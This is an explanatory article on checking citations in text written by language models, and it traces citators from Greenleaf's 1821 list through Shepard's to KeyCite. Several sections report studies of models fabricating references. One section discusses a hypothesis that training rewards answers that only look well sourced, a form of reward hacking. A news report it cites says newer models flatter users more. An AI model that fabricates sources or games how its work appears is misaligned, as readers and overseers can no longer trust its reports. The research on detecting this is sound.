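# Citation checking for research written by language models: citators, automated verification and how to test them

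## Citations, precedent and the ways a model's citation can fail

A citation names a source that the writer offers as support for a claim. Such a source is called an authority. In law it is usually a decided case or a statute, and in science it is usually a published paper. By citing it, the writer implies that the source exists, that it is still valid, and that it says what the writer claims. Few readers check these points. Lawyers have long checked whether a case is still valid by using a citator, an index that lists the later sources that cite each authority and how they treat it. Language models now write court briefs, literature reviews and research reports, and their citations can fail on any of the three points. A citation checker is software that extracts the citations from a text and tests them against outside records.

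*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study of fabricated citations in court filings, gives *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993) as an example of a legal citation. The parties' names come first. The decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, and the cited passage is on page 767, which is the pinpoint. The court and the year are in parentheses. A checker can test each part, and all the parts must agree with one another.

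### Precedent

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a court must generally follow the rules that higher courts in the same system set in earlier cases. Only the holding, the rule the earlier court needed to reach its result, is binding. A lawyer who cites a case is therefore claiming that its rule is still in force. Later courts can affect the rule's status in several ways, which non-lawyers often confuse.

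A court overrules an earlier decision when it declares, in a different case, that the earlier rule is no longer law. The US Supreme Court held in *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986) that states could make gay sex a crime, and overruled *Bowers* in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003).

Reversal happens on appeal, within the same case. The Arizona Supreme Court upheld Ernesto Miranda's conviction in 1965, and the US Supreme Court reversed it the next year in *Miranda v. Arizona*. Lawyers call such events a decision's direct history.

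A court distinguishes an earlier decision when it declines to apply that decision because the facts or the issue differ. *United States v. Robinson* (1973) allowed police to search, without a warrant, the objects an arrested person is carrying. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to extend that rule to the data on an arrested person's phone. *Robinson* still applies to searches of a pocket or a cigarette packet, so a checker that marked it as no longer good law because of *Riley* would be wrong.

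Treatment is how a later case deals with an earlier case that it cites. The later case may follow, distinguish, criticise or overrule the earlier one. Courts also overrule and reverse decisions in part, so that one rule in a decision no longer holds while another still does. Other kinds of authority can lapse too, as when journals retract papers, legislatures amend statutes or medical bodies replace their guidelines.

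### Six ways a citation fails

Liu and colleagues sorted the errors they found in real court filings into five types. Their list leaves out a sixth type, citing a source that has lapsed.

1. No such source. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a federal case in Nevada, a litigant without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case.

2. Details of two sources joined. A lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* cited a Pennsylvania decision, *Tinch*, under a database number that belongs to a New York case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. The same thing happens in science: Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, describe a model that gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. The term "fabricated citation" covers such hybrids as well as references to nothing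 at all.

3. Wrong pinpoint. The case is the right one, but the cited page does not contain the passage. Page 511 in place of page 514 is enough.

4. Altered quotation. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive* put words in quotation marks that do not appear in the cited Supreme Court decision, *Chambers v. NASCO*. Changing a word or two counts as an error here even if the meaning survives.

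5. Misdescribed content. A lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real case, for a rule about what a person suing for defamation must prove. The opinion does not discuss the point. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, a test of model-written claims, give a scientific example: a model cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, as covering time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper calls for answers that do not change over time.

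6. Stale source. The source is real, but a court has since overruled or reversed it, a journal has retracted it, or a newer version has replaced it. A brief that cited *Bowers* today with the right volume, the right page and an accurate quotation would pass every test above.

One citation can fail in several of these ways at once. Different failures must be checked against different records, and this largely determines how hard each is to catch. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary for general readers, that a database lookup can expose a missing case or a mismatched name, but checking pinpoints, quotations and descriptions requires the text of the opinion. Checking for staleness requires a record of what happened after the decision. CourtListener, the large free database of US opinions, has no information on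 whether a precedent is still good law.

### Why a model writes a well-formed reference to nothing

A language model learns from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which. Citations have a rigid form that appears millions of times in that text, so the form is easy to learn. But no pattern links a case's name to its volume and page number, and the text may contain an obscure case's citation only once or not at all. When a user asks for a citation the model has not retained, the model can still produce something in the correct form.

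Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this argument in mathematical form. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and let the model's own probabilities sort one from the other. They prove that, roughly,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting.

The correction terms are small when possible falsehoods far outnumber truths and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. So a model that cannot tell true statements of some kind from false ones will also write false ones. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. Citations to little-known sources look like birthdays in this respect.

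The bound applies to base models, which have been through only this first stage of training, and it does not make invention inevitable. A model that answered "I don't know" whenever it was unsure would avoid the error. Kalai and colleagues argue that the later stages of training discourage this, because most tests of models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for an admission of ignorance, so a wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know".

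Some experimental evidence suggests that training after the base model stage affects how often models fabricate citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on US case law, computing-related science and medicine to twelve openly released models, some of them base models and some with further training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in the base models and 56.7% in the others. When Naboulsi changed only the prompt, asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the models with further training and lowered it in the three base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. However, a fourth base model, added later, fabricated more when asked. Training may have rewarded answers that looked well sourced to someone who never opened the sources, which Naboulsi calls possible but unproven. Instruction-following would also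 explain the result, since a model trained to do what users ask supplies citations on request, whether or not it has any.

Access to search removes part of the cause, since the model can copy a reference instead of composing one. On research questions, Fan and colleagues found that web search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Search helped less with content, and even with it the cited source failed to support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's. Fan and colleagues attributed this partly to the models being unable to open PDFs directly from the links they found. An automated judge produced these figures, and it agreed with human annotators more often about references (97%) than about content (87.9%).

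Search-enabled models also still make up web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in answers from ten such systems, mostly from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, the main public archive of web pages. The archive has gaps, so a few of those pages may once have existed. The rate was 10.7% for agents that carry out long research tasks and 4.8% for models with simple search, but the two agents in the sample differed widely, at 13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's. Rao and colleagues suspect that some systems combine patterns from retrieved pages into new, plausible addresses.

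Training with search may even make models more likely to invent references when they can't search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares pairs of open models from 2025 and 2026 without internet access. The newer models cited far more, and in every pair the newer model produced more fake references per response. The paper conjectures that models rewarded for citing what they retrieve keep citing when they can't retrieve anything.

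### How often models fabricate citations

In the longest comparison of model generations in law, Liu and colleagues at Princeton gave eight models 92 prompts for legal documents, based on filings in which courts had found fabricated citations. Each model had once been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They collected over 8,000 case citations and checked them all against CourtListener and Westlaw, a subscription database. They counted a citation as fabricated if no such case existed or if the case name did not match the volume and page.

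Liu and colleagues tested two releases of GPT-3.5, four of GPT-4o, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, all released between late 2023 and November 2025. The GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%, but the rate for GPT-5.1 was 6.57%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001).

The newer models also put more citations into each document, which raises the odds that at least one is bad. If errors were independent, a brief with twenty citations would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one fabrication at a rate of 1.23%, and about a 74% chance at 6.57%. The cited cases also became more obscure, and obscure cases take longer to verify. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o release. All these rates are lower bounds on the rate of bad citations, because the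 test did not check pinpoints, quotations, content or staleness. They also come from one company's free models, the latest of which is now a year old.

The most complete figures for 2026 models come from biomedicine. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. The models invented a paper in 55.4% of all 24,518 responses, and the five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3% of theirs. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the answers it gave were fabricated. GPT-5.5 got every field of the citation right in 48.1% of responses. Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the author list was right only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and invented the co-authors.

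These percentages are not directly comparable with the legal ones. A model drafting a brief can choose a famous case, whereas the biomedical test required a reference for a particular passage, and 50 of the 69 passages had carried a fabricated reference in print. However, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Vladimir Gubailovsky from November 2026, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever invented references. The study reran the prompts from older papers on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Prompts that earlier models failed on may be easier than the biomedical passages, and some of the models are more recent. It seems safest to treat the fabrication rate as varying with the model, the prompt and the obscurity of the subject, and to measure it for the use at hand.

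### Fabricated references in print

Invented references also survive editing and peer review. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz et al. (2026) report an audit of 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Their software compared each of the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier with its PubMed record, then searched four databases for the titles that did not match. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose tenfold, from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

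The sharpest increase came in mid-2024, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), and that timing fits the spread of AI writing tools. But the audit could not establish the cause. Topaz and colleagues say the references could have come from careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct or paper mills, which are businesses that produce manuscripts for sale. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) adds a similar caution to a separate estimate of about 147,000 invented references across four archives in 2025.

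### Recall, precision and false alarms

Three numbers describe how well a checker works. Recall is the share of all bad citations that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged citations that are bad. The false-alarm rate is the share of good citations that it flags. If a brief has 100 citations, 10 of them bad, and a checker flags 12, of which 8 are bad, the checker's recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Its false-alarm rate is 4 out of 90, or 4.4%.

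Precision depends heavily on how common bad citations are. The *Lancet* audit found about one fabricated reference in 24,000. The same checker, run on the audit's 97.1 million references, would catch about 3,200 fabrications and wrongly flag about 4.3 million good references, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. This is why Topaz and colleagues passed their flags through several filters. Three reviewers then examined a sample of 500 and put precision at 91%. Nobody estimated recall, which would have required searching for fabrications among the references the software had passed, so the true number in those papers could be well above 4,046.

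A checker can serve as an oversight layer, meaning a check separate from the model that runs before anyone relies on the output. In that role, its two kinds of error have different consequences. A false alarm takes up some of a person's time, while a missed fabrication reaches a reader who may trust it more because a checker has passed it.

"Separate" refers to where the evidence comes from. Liu and colleagues, who also built a benchmark for citation checkers, distinguish methods that draw on the model's own process, such as asking it several times and comparing the answers, from methods that work independently of it. An oversight layer is an independent method. It may use a language model, as the *Lancet* audit did to sort formatting slips from likely fabrications, but its verdict has to rest on outside records. Timing also matters, because when the person filing a brief does not check it,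 opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to, and any court sanction comes after they have spent the time.

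## From printed lists of overruled cases to online citators

The printed text of a court decision does not change when a later court overrules it, so a lawyer has to find the later case to learn that the rule no longer holds. Citators grew out of attempts to make that search quicker.

Indexes of cited cases are older than citators. Shapiro (2021), in *Most Cited Legal Scholars Revisited*, traces them to 1743, when a volume of English cases, *Raymond's Reports*, included a table of case names with the cited cases in italics. The table showed which earlier cases had been cited, but not how the judges had treated them.

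### Greenleaf's list

Early in the nineteenth century Simon Greenleaf, the only lawyer in Gray, Maine, relied in court on an English decision that a later court had overruled, and the judges gave it no weight. Ogden (1993), in *Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law*, a history of American citators, explains that American publishers had issued only eighteen volumes of case reports by 1810, so lawyers relied on English cases, and a lawyer in a small town had no convenient way to find out which of them had been overruled.

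In 1821 Greenleaf published *A Collection of Cases Overruled, Doubted, or Limited in Their Application*, which listed about 600 cases. One entry concerns *Brown v. Dawkes*, which had allowed a person to sue over the words "thou art a pillory knave". Greenleaf noted that *Smith's Case* contradicted it, and gave the page. He had blank leaves bound into the book so that owners could add to it. Other editors enlarged the list to 3,000 cases by 1840, and the last edition appeared in 1856.

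Reviewers welcomed the book but complained that it missed many overruled cases. They also objected that when a decision settled several points, Greenleaf often did not say which one had been overruled, so a lawyer relying on one point could not tell whether the overruling affected it.

Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who also heard federal cases in Maine, gave Greenleaf his own list of overruled cases. He had already proposed a more compact design in an August 1818 letter to Henry Wheaton, who published the Supreme Court's decisions and was preparing a digest, a subject guide to them. Story suggested adding a table of cases that later courts had doubted, overruled or explained, with a letter for each treatment, such as D for doubted and O for overruled. Wheaton's digest came out without the table. Story also knew that the letters would be hard to assign. He told Greenleaf in 1819 that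 judges sometimes hinted at doubts about a case but mixed them so thoroughly with other remarks that the two were difficult to separate.

English lawyers needed such lists less than American lawyers did. The House of Lords, then the highest court, treated its own decisions as binding for much of the nineteenth century, and announced only in 1966 that it would depart from them. American judges overruled and limited earlier decisions much more freely, and courts in different states could treat the same case differently.

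### Linn and the rival designs of the 1870s

No single book could keep up with every American and English court, so compilers began to cover one state at a time. Samuel Linn's index of Pennsylvania cases, published in 1857, listed each decision of the state's supreme court (the cited case) with the later decisions of that court that referred to it (the citing cases). Linn gave the exact page of each reference and used asterisks to distinguish references in the judges' opinions from those in the lawyers' arguments. He explains in his preface that a reader can trace a legal principle backwards by following the citations in an opinion, but needs an index to trace it forwards, because an opinion cannot cite cases that do not exist yet.

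In a second part, Linn listed the cases whose authority later decisions had affected, and quoted what the later court had written. He called a case overruled only if the court had used that word. He knew that courts often overruled cases in effect without saying so, but thought guessing would be more misleading. This rule avoids false alarms but misses some cases that are no longer good law. Shepard's, the citator that later dominated the market, adopted a similar policy. Ogden found that, as of 1993, Shepard's still had not marked *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which upheld racial segregation, as overruled, almost forty years after the Supreme Court rejected segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*.

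About a dozen citation books appeared in the 1870s. Compilers had limited time and pages, so they had to choose between covering more courts and saying more about each citing case. The books that Ogden describes differ in how they balance the two.

| Compiler | Coverage | Shows treatment? | Shows the point of law? | Regular updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linn, 1857 | Pennsylvania | Yes, by quotation | Yes, by quotation | No |
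| Bigelow, 1873 | America, England and Ireland | Yes, but omits cases that followed or affirmed | No | No |
| Wendling, 1874 | Illinois | No | No | No |
| Desty, 1878 | All cases cited by US federal courts | Yes, by letter | Yes, in a phrase | No |
| Shepard, from the 1870s | One state at a time | No | No | Yes |
| King and Leonard, from 1892 | One state at a time | Yes, by letter | Yes, by number | Yes, for a few years |

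Melville Bigelow, a law teacher in Boston, collected 20,000 cases from more than 4,000 volumes but had no room to comment on any of them. Robert Desty fit more information into the same space. His *Federal Citations* covered 27,000 cases and used thirteen letters to show how later cases had treated earlier ones, an idea Story had suggested sixty years before. For example, under an old New York case, Desty gave the subject as "Seamen's wages, on sale of vessel" and then listed two later federal citations, the first with a Q in front of it. A lawyer could often tell from such an entry whether a citing case was worth reading.

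### Frank Shepard's gummed slips

Frank Shepard was a salesman who had worked in Chicago for the firm that published George Wendling's Illinois index. According to LexisNexis, which now owns Shepard's, he noticed on his sales visits that lawyers kept notes of later decisions in the margins of their case reports. He sold them these notes in print, as lists of citing cases on gummed paper. The buyer cut the lists apart and pasted each one beside the case it concerned, which Shepard's instructions said "any office boy" could do.

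Ogden could not find a copy of the first set, but found a sheet from 1887 for the first volume of the *Massachusetts Reports*. The entry for the case on page 1 consists of four later citations. One is "129 60", meaning page 60 of volume 129. The sheet does not show whether the later decisions followed, distinguished or overruled the case, so a lawyer had to look up all four.

The date of that first set is uncertain. The company traditionally dated it to 1873, and LexisNexis still does. Ogden points to evidence for 1875, including a notice in the *Chicago Legal News* that September announcing that Shepard was leaving his employer to run a new branch office for another law publisher. In a recent *Michigan Bar Journal* column, *Shepardizing citation research*, Klemp-Skirvin treats the question as open.

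As a single volume, Shepard's product was worse than Desty's, but Shepard sold supplements and planned from the start to cover every state. Desty did not promise to keep his book current, and neither did most of the other compilers. A case that Desty had marked as followed might since have been overruled, and a reader could not tell from his book. Shepard's bare list could at least lead a lawyer to last year's overruling. It was also cheaper to keep current, because a careful clerk could copy out citations, while someone with legal training had to read each citing case to assign a treatment.

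Ogden credits Shepard's success to coverage that was uniform, reliable and current. That is probably right, but a rival that also offered supplements failed. In 1892 two lawyers in Dublin, Texas, A.C. King and H.B. Leonard, began to publish citators that used letters to show how later cases had treated a decision and numbers to show the point of law. In 1894 the magazine of West, the dominant publisher of case reports, carried a complaint that "annotation pasters" sent lawyers to look up one irrelevant citation after another. The next year West began to sell King and Leonard's citators for its own reports, but the series seems to have stopped after the first few volumes. Ogden's guesses at the cause include a lack of subscribers and the cost of the editorial work. Shepard had also started nearly twenty years earlier.

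### The entry takes its modern form

Shepard died in 1900. Around that time his company replaced gummed paper with bound volumes, and by 1903 reviewers were praising additions that its competitors had offered for years. A letter showed whether the citing case had affirmed, criticised, distinguished, explained, followed, harmonised, limited, modified or overruled the cited case. A small numeral showed which point of law the later court had cited, using the numbered summary that publishers print at the head of each case. The volumes also gave parallel citations, which list other places where the same case was printed.

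William Adair, a former executive of the company, later explained the format to scientists with an invented example in *Citation Indexes for Scientific Literature* (1955). A lawyer who wants to check 101 Mass 210, a case in the *Massachusetts Reports*, finds that number in Shepard's and reads the list beneath it. Five of the list's nine lines are as follows.

| Line in the list | Meaning |
|---|---|
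| 112 Mass 65 | A later Massachusetts case cited it |
| e 130 Mass 89 | A later case explained it |
| d 192 Mass 69 | A later case distinguished it on the facts |
| a 281 U.S. 63 | The US Supreme Court affirmed it |
| 35 H.L.R. 76 | An article in the *Harvard Law Review* cited it |

An "o" before a line means that the later case overruled the case being checked, and an "r" means that a higher court reversed it. The letters cover both direct history (reversal) and treatment (overruling). Adair's list contains neither letter, so the lawyer can still rely on the case. Adair left out the small figures that indicate the point of law.

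The format has changed little since 1903. Competing citators survived well into the twentieth century, but Shepard's gradually replaced them, and "Shepardize" became the usual verb for checking a case. Jerry Giesler, later a famous defence lawyer, learned the word through an experience much like Greenleaf's. He lost an early case by relying on a decision that a higher court had reversed, and the judge called him into chambers and told him always to Shepardize.

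### A citation index for science

In 1953 Adair wrote to Eugene Garfield, who was working on a Johns Hopkins University project to index medical literature by machine. Garfield had noticed while studying review articles that a sentence followed by a reference works as a short description of the paper it cites, but he could not see how to build an index from this. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalled going to a Baltimore library to look at Shepard's, which he had never heard of. He realised that he had to reverse the index, so that readers looked up a document instead of a subject and found everything that had cited it listed beneath.

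Garfield (1955), in *Citation Indexes for Science*, proposed such an index for research papers. The first benefit he named was that scholars could find criticisms of a paper before relying on it, and so avoid citing "fraudulent, incomplete, or obsolete data". The main obstacle was size. Shepard's had added about a million citations in 1953, and Garfield estimated that the scientific literature could be 50 to 100 times larger. He suggested starting with a limited set of journals and using punched cards.

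Garfield also tried the idea by hand. He searched more than 500 articles in one journal for references to a famous paper on stress by the physiologist Hans Selye, and found 23 that cited it. None of the 23 appeared under "Adaptation", the obvious subject heading, in the standard medical index. But many of the references gave readers very little information. Garfield called many of them "absolutely unnecessary" in an earlier draft, *Association-of-Ideas Techniques in Documentation* (1954).

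Garfield's codes showed whether a citing item was a review, an abstract or an original article, but not whether it confirmed or disputed the paper it cited. In this respect his design resembled Shepard's gummed slips more than the volumes of 1903, and a scientist would have to read the later work to find out whether it had discredited a paper. The *Science Citation Index* appeared in 1964 with 1.4 million citations from 613 journals (Grant, 2014, *SCI Celebrates 50th Anniversary*). *Citation Indexing Revisited* (2018) names Adair, the physicist J.D. Bernal and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg among the people who shaped Garfield's thinking in the 1950s.

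### The move online

The first online citator, Auto-Cite, supplied parallel citations and some direct history but did not show how other cases had treated a decision. Lawyers Co-op, a legal publisher, had developed Auto-Cite in the late 1960s so that its own editors could verify cases. Lexis, one of the two large commercial databases of US law, opened it to some subscribers in about 1975. Westlaw, West's competing database, put Shepard's online in 1980, and Lexis had added Shepard's by 1983. In 1984 Westlaw also released Insta-Cite, a commercial version of the system West used to check its own publications.

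With Shepard's online, lawyers no longer had to search through a bound volume and a pile of supplements, but the information was no newer. Lexis and Westlaw could put the text of a decision online within days or hours, while its citations took months to reach Shepard's. A Shepard's executive told Ogden in 1992 that the editors had to wait about three months after a decision for West's numbered summaries, called headnotes. They needed the headnotes to add the small figures that showed which point a later court had cited, a feature that had made the 1903 volumes more useful.

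Westlaw and Shepard's partly solved the problem in 1989 with Shepard's Preview, which took citations directly from the text of West's newest cases. Lawyers could also search the full text of recent opinions for a case's citation, but they then had to read each result, as a buyer of the gummed slips would have.

The new systems had gaps too, so a lawyer who found no negative history for a case could not be sure that there was none. Ogden cites two studies from the 1980s. One found that Auto-Cite and Insta-Cite generally left out decisions that the reports list only in a table, even when such a decision had changed the standing of an earlier case. The other found that neither system reliably recorded pending appeals.

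### The first automatic cite-checkers

Checking a whole brief still meant finding every citation in it. Software for this went on sale in the second half of the 1980s, but the first programs checked only whether citations were correctly formatted. Welch and Bayer (1989) reviewed two of them, CiteRite II and CompuCite, in *Computerized Citation Checking Revisited*. Each program picked out the citations in a word-processed file, including those in footnotes, and checked them against the *Bluebook*, the standard American citation manual, and a built-in list of case reports and journals. It then listed the problems it found in a separate file. CiteRite II took under three minutes to check an eight-page memo with several dozen citations, and CompuCite took twelve.

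CompuCite could also produce a table of the cases cited. If the table listed the same case once under the Southern District of New York and once under the Northern District, at least one entry had to be wrong. This checked substance, but only by comparing the document with itself. Welch and Bayer wrote that no program could yet detect a wrong page or year, or a source that did not support the writer's point. An invented case in perfect *Bluebook* form would presumably have passed. They had a lower opinion of the earlier versions, which they expected to increase the number of errors because lawyers would trust them too much, but this was their judgement as reviewers and they did not measure the effect.

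Around 1990, the database companies connected this kind of software to their citators. The new programs, including CheckCite and WestCheck, extracted the case citations from a document, ran each one through Shepard's and either Auto-Cite or Insta-Cite, and sent the results back to the lawyer's computer. Unlike CiteRite II and CompuCite, they were full citation checkers. WestCheck is still in use and, according to Thomson Reuters' *Check Citations*, now tags any citation it cannot verify.

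LLRX's *Advanced Citation Tools and the Integration of the Legal Technology Workspace* (2001) warned lawyers that the automated tools WestCheck and CheckCite processed a document quickly but that someone still had to review the results. This review limited the time saved, because a citator may list dozens of later cases for each authority, and a person has to decide which of them affect the point in the brief.

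### KeyCite and the end of the shared citator

For most of the 1980s and 1990s, Lexis and Westlaw both offered Shepard's. In 1996 Reed Elsevier, the owner of Lexis, took a half share in Shepard's (Los Angeles Times, *Times Mirror, Reed-Elsevier Complete Deal*, 1996), which left Westlaw dependent on a competitor for a tool its customers considered essential. Westlaw launched its own citator, KeyCite, in the autumn of 1997. The following April, Reed Elsevier agreed to buy the other half of Shepard's (CNNfn, *LA Times publisher will sell legal holdings to Reed Elsevier for $1.65B*, 1998), and Shepard's left Westlaw on 2 July 1999.

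Competition improved both products. A 1998 comparison by Shapiro found that KeyCite returned significantly more citing references than Shepard's, mostly because it included unpublished decisions and law review articles. Shepard's responded in March 1999 with a new version that drew on the whole Lexis database (Liebert, 1999, *New Shepard's vs. KeyCite*). Lawyers could now search the citing cases by keyword. Both services let them narrow the list by court or date, or show only negative treatments. Each charged $3.75 a search.

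Liebert, a law librarian, thought that speed and accuracy mattered most to practising lawyers, but found that no independent study had concentrated on them. Each company's sales staff could always find errors in the other's results, which proved little. Liebert expected both services to report reversals and overrulings well, since these are usually not hard to determine. Subtler treatments were harder to judge, and a fair test would need to follow a large sample of cases over time.

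## How a citator assigns its flags and how often they are wrong

A modern citator must determine how each new court opinion affects every earlier case it cites. Most lawyers first see the result as a coloured symbol beside the earlier case. Liebert expected citators to do best on reversals and overrulings. Later tests partly supported this, but they also found that some citators had recorded an overruling as a milder treatment.

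*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which the US Supreme Court decided in June 2024, is a good opinion to follow through the process. Fishing companies had challenged a federal rule that made herring boats pay for the observers who monitored them. Two appeals courts upheld the rule under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

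### The path of one opinion

Software first finds the citations. Judges normally give a case's volume and page once and then switch to short forms, such as "*Chevron*" or "*id.*", which means the source just cited. The software has to match these short forms to the full citation to find every passage that discusses the case.

The citator then links each citation to the case it cites. *Chevron* appears at 467 U.S. 837 in the official reports and at 104 S. Ct. 2778 in West's, and both citations must lead to the same record. Names don't reliably identify a case, since the Supreme Court decision and one of the appeals court decisions in the fishing dispute are both called *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

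Citators next separate direct history from treatment. The Supreme Court set aside the judgments of both appeals courts, so its ruling is part of the direct history of those two decisions. *Chevron* arose from a different dispute, about air pollution, so its overruling counts as treatment. Jenkins Law Library's *Case Verification* shows that KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's citator, BCite, put the two kinds of information under separate tabs.

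Choosing a treatment label takes legal judgement. At Shepard's, lawyers employed as editors choose it using the definitions in LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal Indicators and Analysis Phrases*. "Overruled by" means that the citing case expressly overrules or disapproves all or part of the cited case. This label is easy to choose for *Chevron*, because *Loper Bright* expressly overrules it. "Abrogated by" means that the citing case has the same effect without saying so explicitly. "Questioned by" means that the citing court doubts the case is still valid because of a later development, such as an overruling by another court. "Criticised by" means that the citing court disagrees with the case but may have no power to change its status.

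KeyCite's labels follow the wording of the opinions more closely. In *Yellow Flag Fever*, a law librarian's study of the two main citators, Kirschenfeld (2016) counted 57 differently worded labels on 227 cases that KeyCite had flagged yellow. Westlaw's guides did not define these labels.

The citator also ties the citing passage to a point of law, usually through the cited case's headnotes, so that a lawyer who cares about only one point can narrow the list. Lexis and Westlaw write different headnotes and match them differently, so the narrowed lists differ too. In 2013, Susan Nevelow Mart, a law librarian, compared the results for headnotes in 90 cases and found an overlap of only 33%. Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026) reports Mart's finding that 42% of the cases Shepard's returned were relevant and missing from KeyCite's results, and 31% of KeyCite's were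 relevant and missing from Shepard's. Filevine sells a competing citator. These figures concern the search for useful cases, not how often a warning is wrong.

Finally, the citator combines all the labels on a case into one flag, and the most serious label generally determines its colour. *Chevron* has thousands of later citations, many from courts that followed it, but one decision overruling it is enough to give it a red flag.

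These steps happen at different times. LLRX's *One More Look at Shepard's Citation Service* (1999) reported that a new case appeared in Shepard's on essentially the day Lexis put it online, but the editors took another 24 to 48 hours to add treatments. KeyCite posted negative treatment within 72 hours and finished its analysis in up to five days. Until the treatment was added, a lawyer could find an overruling case in the list without any sign that it had overruled the earlier case. Both services may well be faster now.

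### The same treatment in different colours

The three citators do not give the same treatment the same colour. The Shepard's column below follows LexisNexis' definitions. The other two columns rely partly on results from past use of the services, reported by Kirschenfeld and NJLLA's *Three citators* (a short test by a New Jersey law librarian), so they may miss recent changes.

| What the later court did | Shepard's | KeyCite | BCite |
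|---|---|---|---|
| Overruled the case | Red | Red | Red |
| Criticised it | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Distinguished it | Yellow | Yellow | Blue |
| Discussed or explained it without taking a side | Blue | No flag | Positive |
| Followed it | Green | No flag | Positive |

Shepard's also has an orange signal for cases whose validity a later court has questioned. Blue means "distinguished" in BCite and "analysis available" in Shepard's, and dozens of courts may have followed a case that has no flag in KeyCite. A program that reads the signals therefore needs separate rules for each service.

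### What a colour leaves out

A red signal may concern only one of a case's holdings. *Chevron* set the rule for when judges should defer to agencies, and it also held that, under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency could let states treat a whole factory as a single source of pollution. *Loper Bright* overruled the first holding and expressly left the second in place. A brief that cites *Chevron* for its Clean Air Act holding therefore cites valid law, despite the red signal. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Citation Guide Part 2* warns that certain issues in a red-marked case may still be valid, and Westlaw's red flag means only that the case is no longer good law on at least one point.

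A yellow flag covers even more situations, including when a later court distinguishes the case. Distinguishing a case leaves it fully in force, as *Riley* left *Robinson*, and courts will eventually distinguish a case they cite often, because its reasoning won't fit the facts of every later case. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Editorial Phrases* also assigns yellow to a motion asking the Texas Supreme Court for more time to file an application, which has no bearing on whether the decision was right. In LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal vs. Westlaw KeyCite* (2026), a comparison of 1,000 cases, 23.2% had a yellow signal in Shepard's and 20.3% had one in KeyCite. A citation checker that rejected every yellow case would reject at least a fifth of a sample like this, and most of those rejections would probably be false alarms.

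Some newer products start from the passage a lawyer wants to cite. The user of Filevine's citator highlights a few sentences, and the software looks for later opinions that undercut them. A lawyer is then less likely to reject a valid rule because the case was overruled on another point. But Filevine's product manager told Legal Tech Monitor (*Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite*, 2026) that a lawyer who checked one holding might not learn that a court had reversed the case on another. The company had not tested how often its software would catch such reversals.

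### Overruling without the word

Editors can confidently record an overruling when judges use the word, as they did in *Loper Bright*, but judges often do not. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court concluded that "separate but equal" had no place in public education and wrote that "any language in *Plessy v. Ferguson* contrary to this finding is rejected". It did not say that it was overruling *Plessy*, and it ruled only on schools, while *Plessy* concerned railway carriages. An editor who required explicit words had no basis for the label, which is why *Plessy* still lacked it in 1993. Ogden notes that the same was true of many cases on a list of overruled decisions compiled by Supreme Court Justice William O. Douglas.

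The label "abrogated by" partly fills the gap by letting editors record an overruling that the judges left implicit. To use it, editors must make the kind of judgement that Linn avoided.

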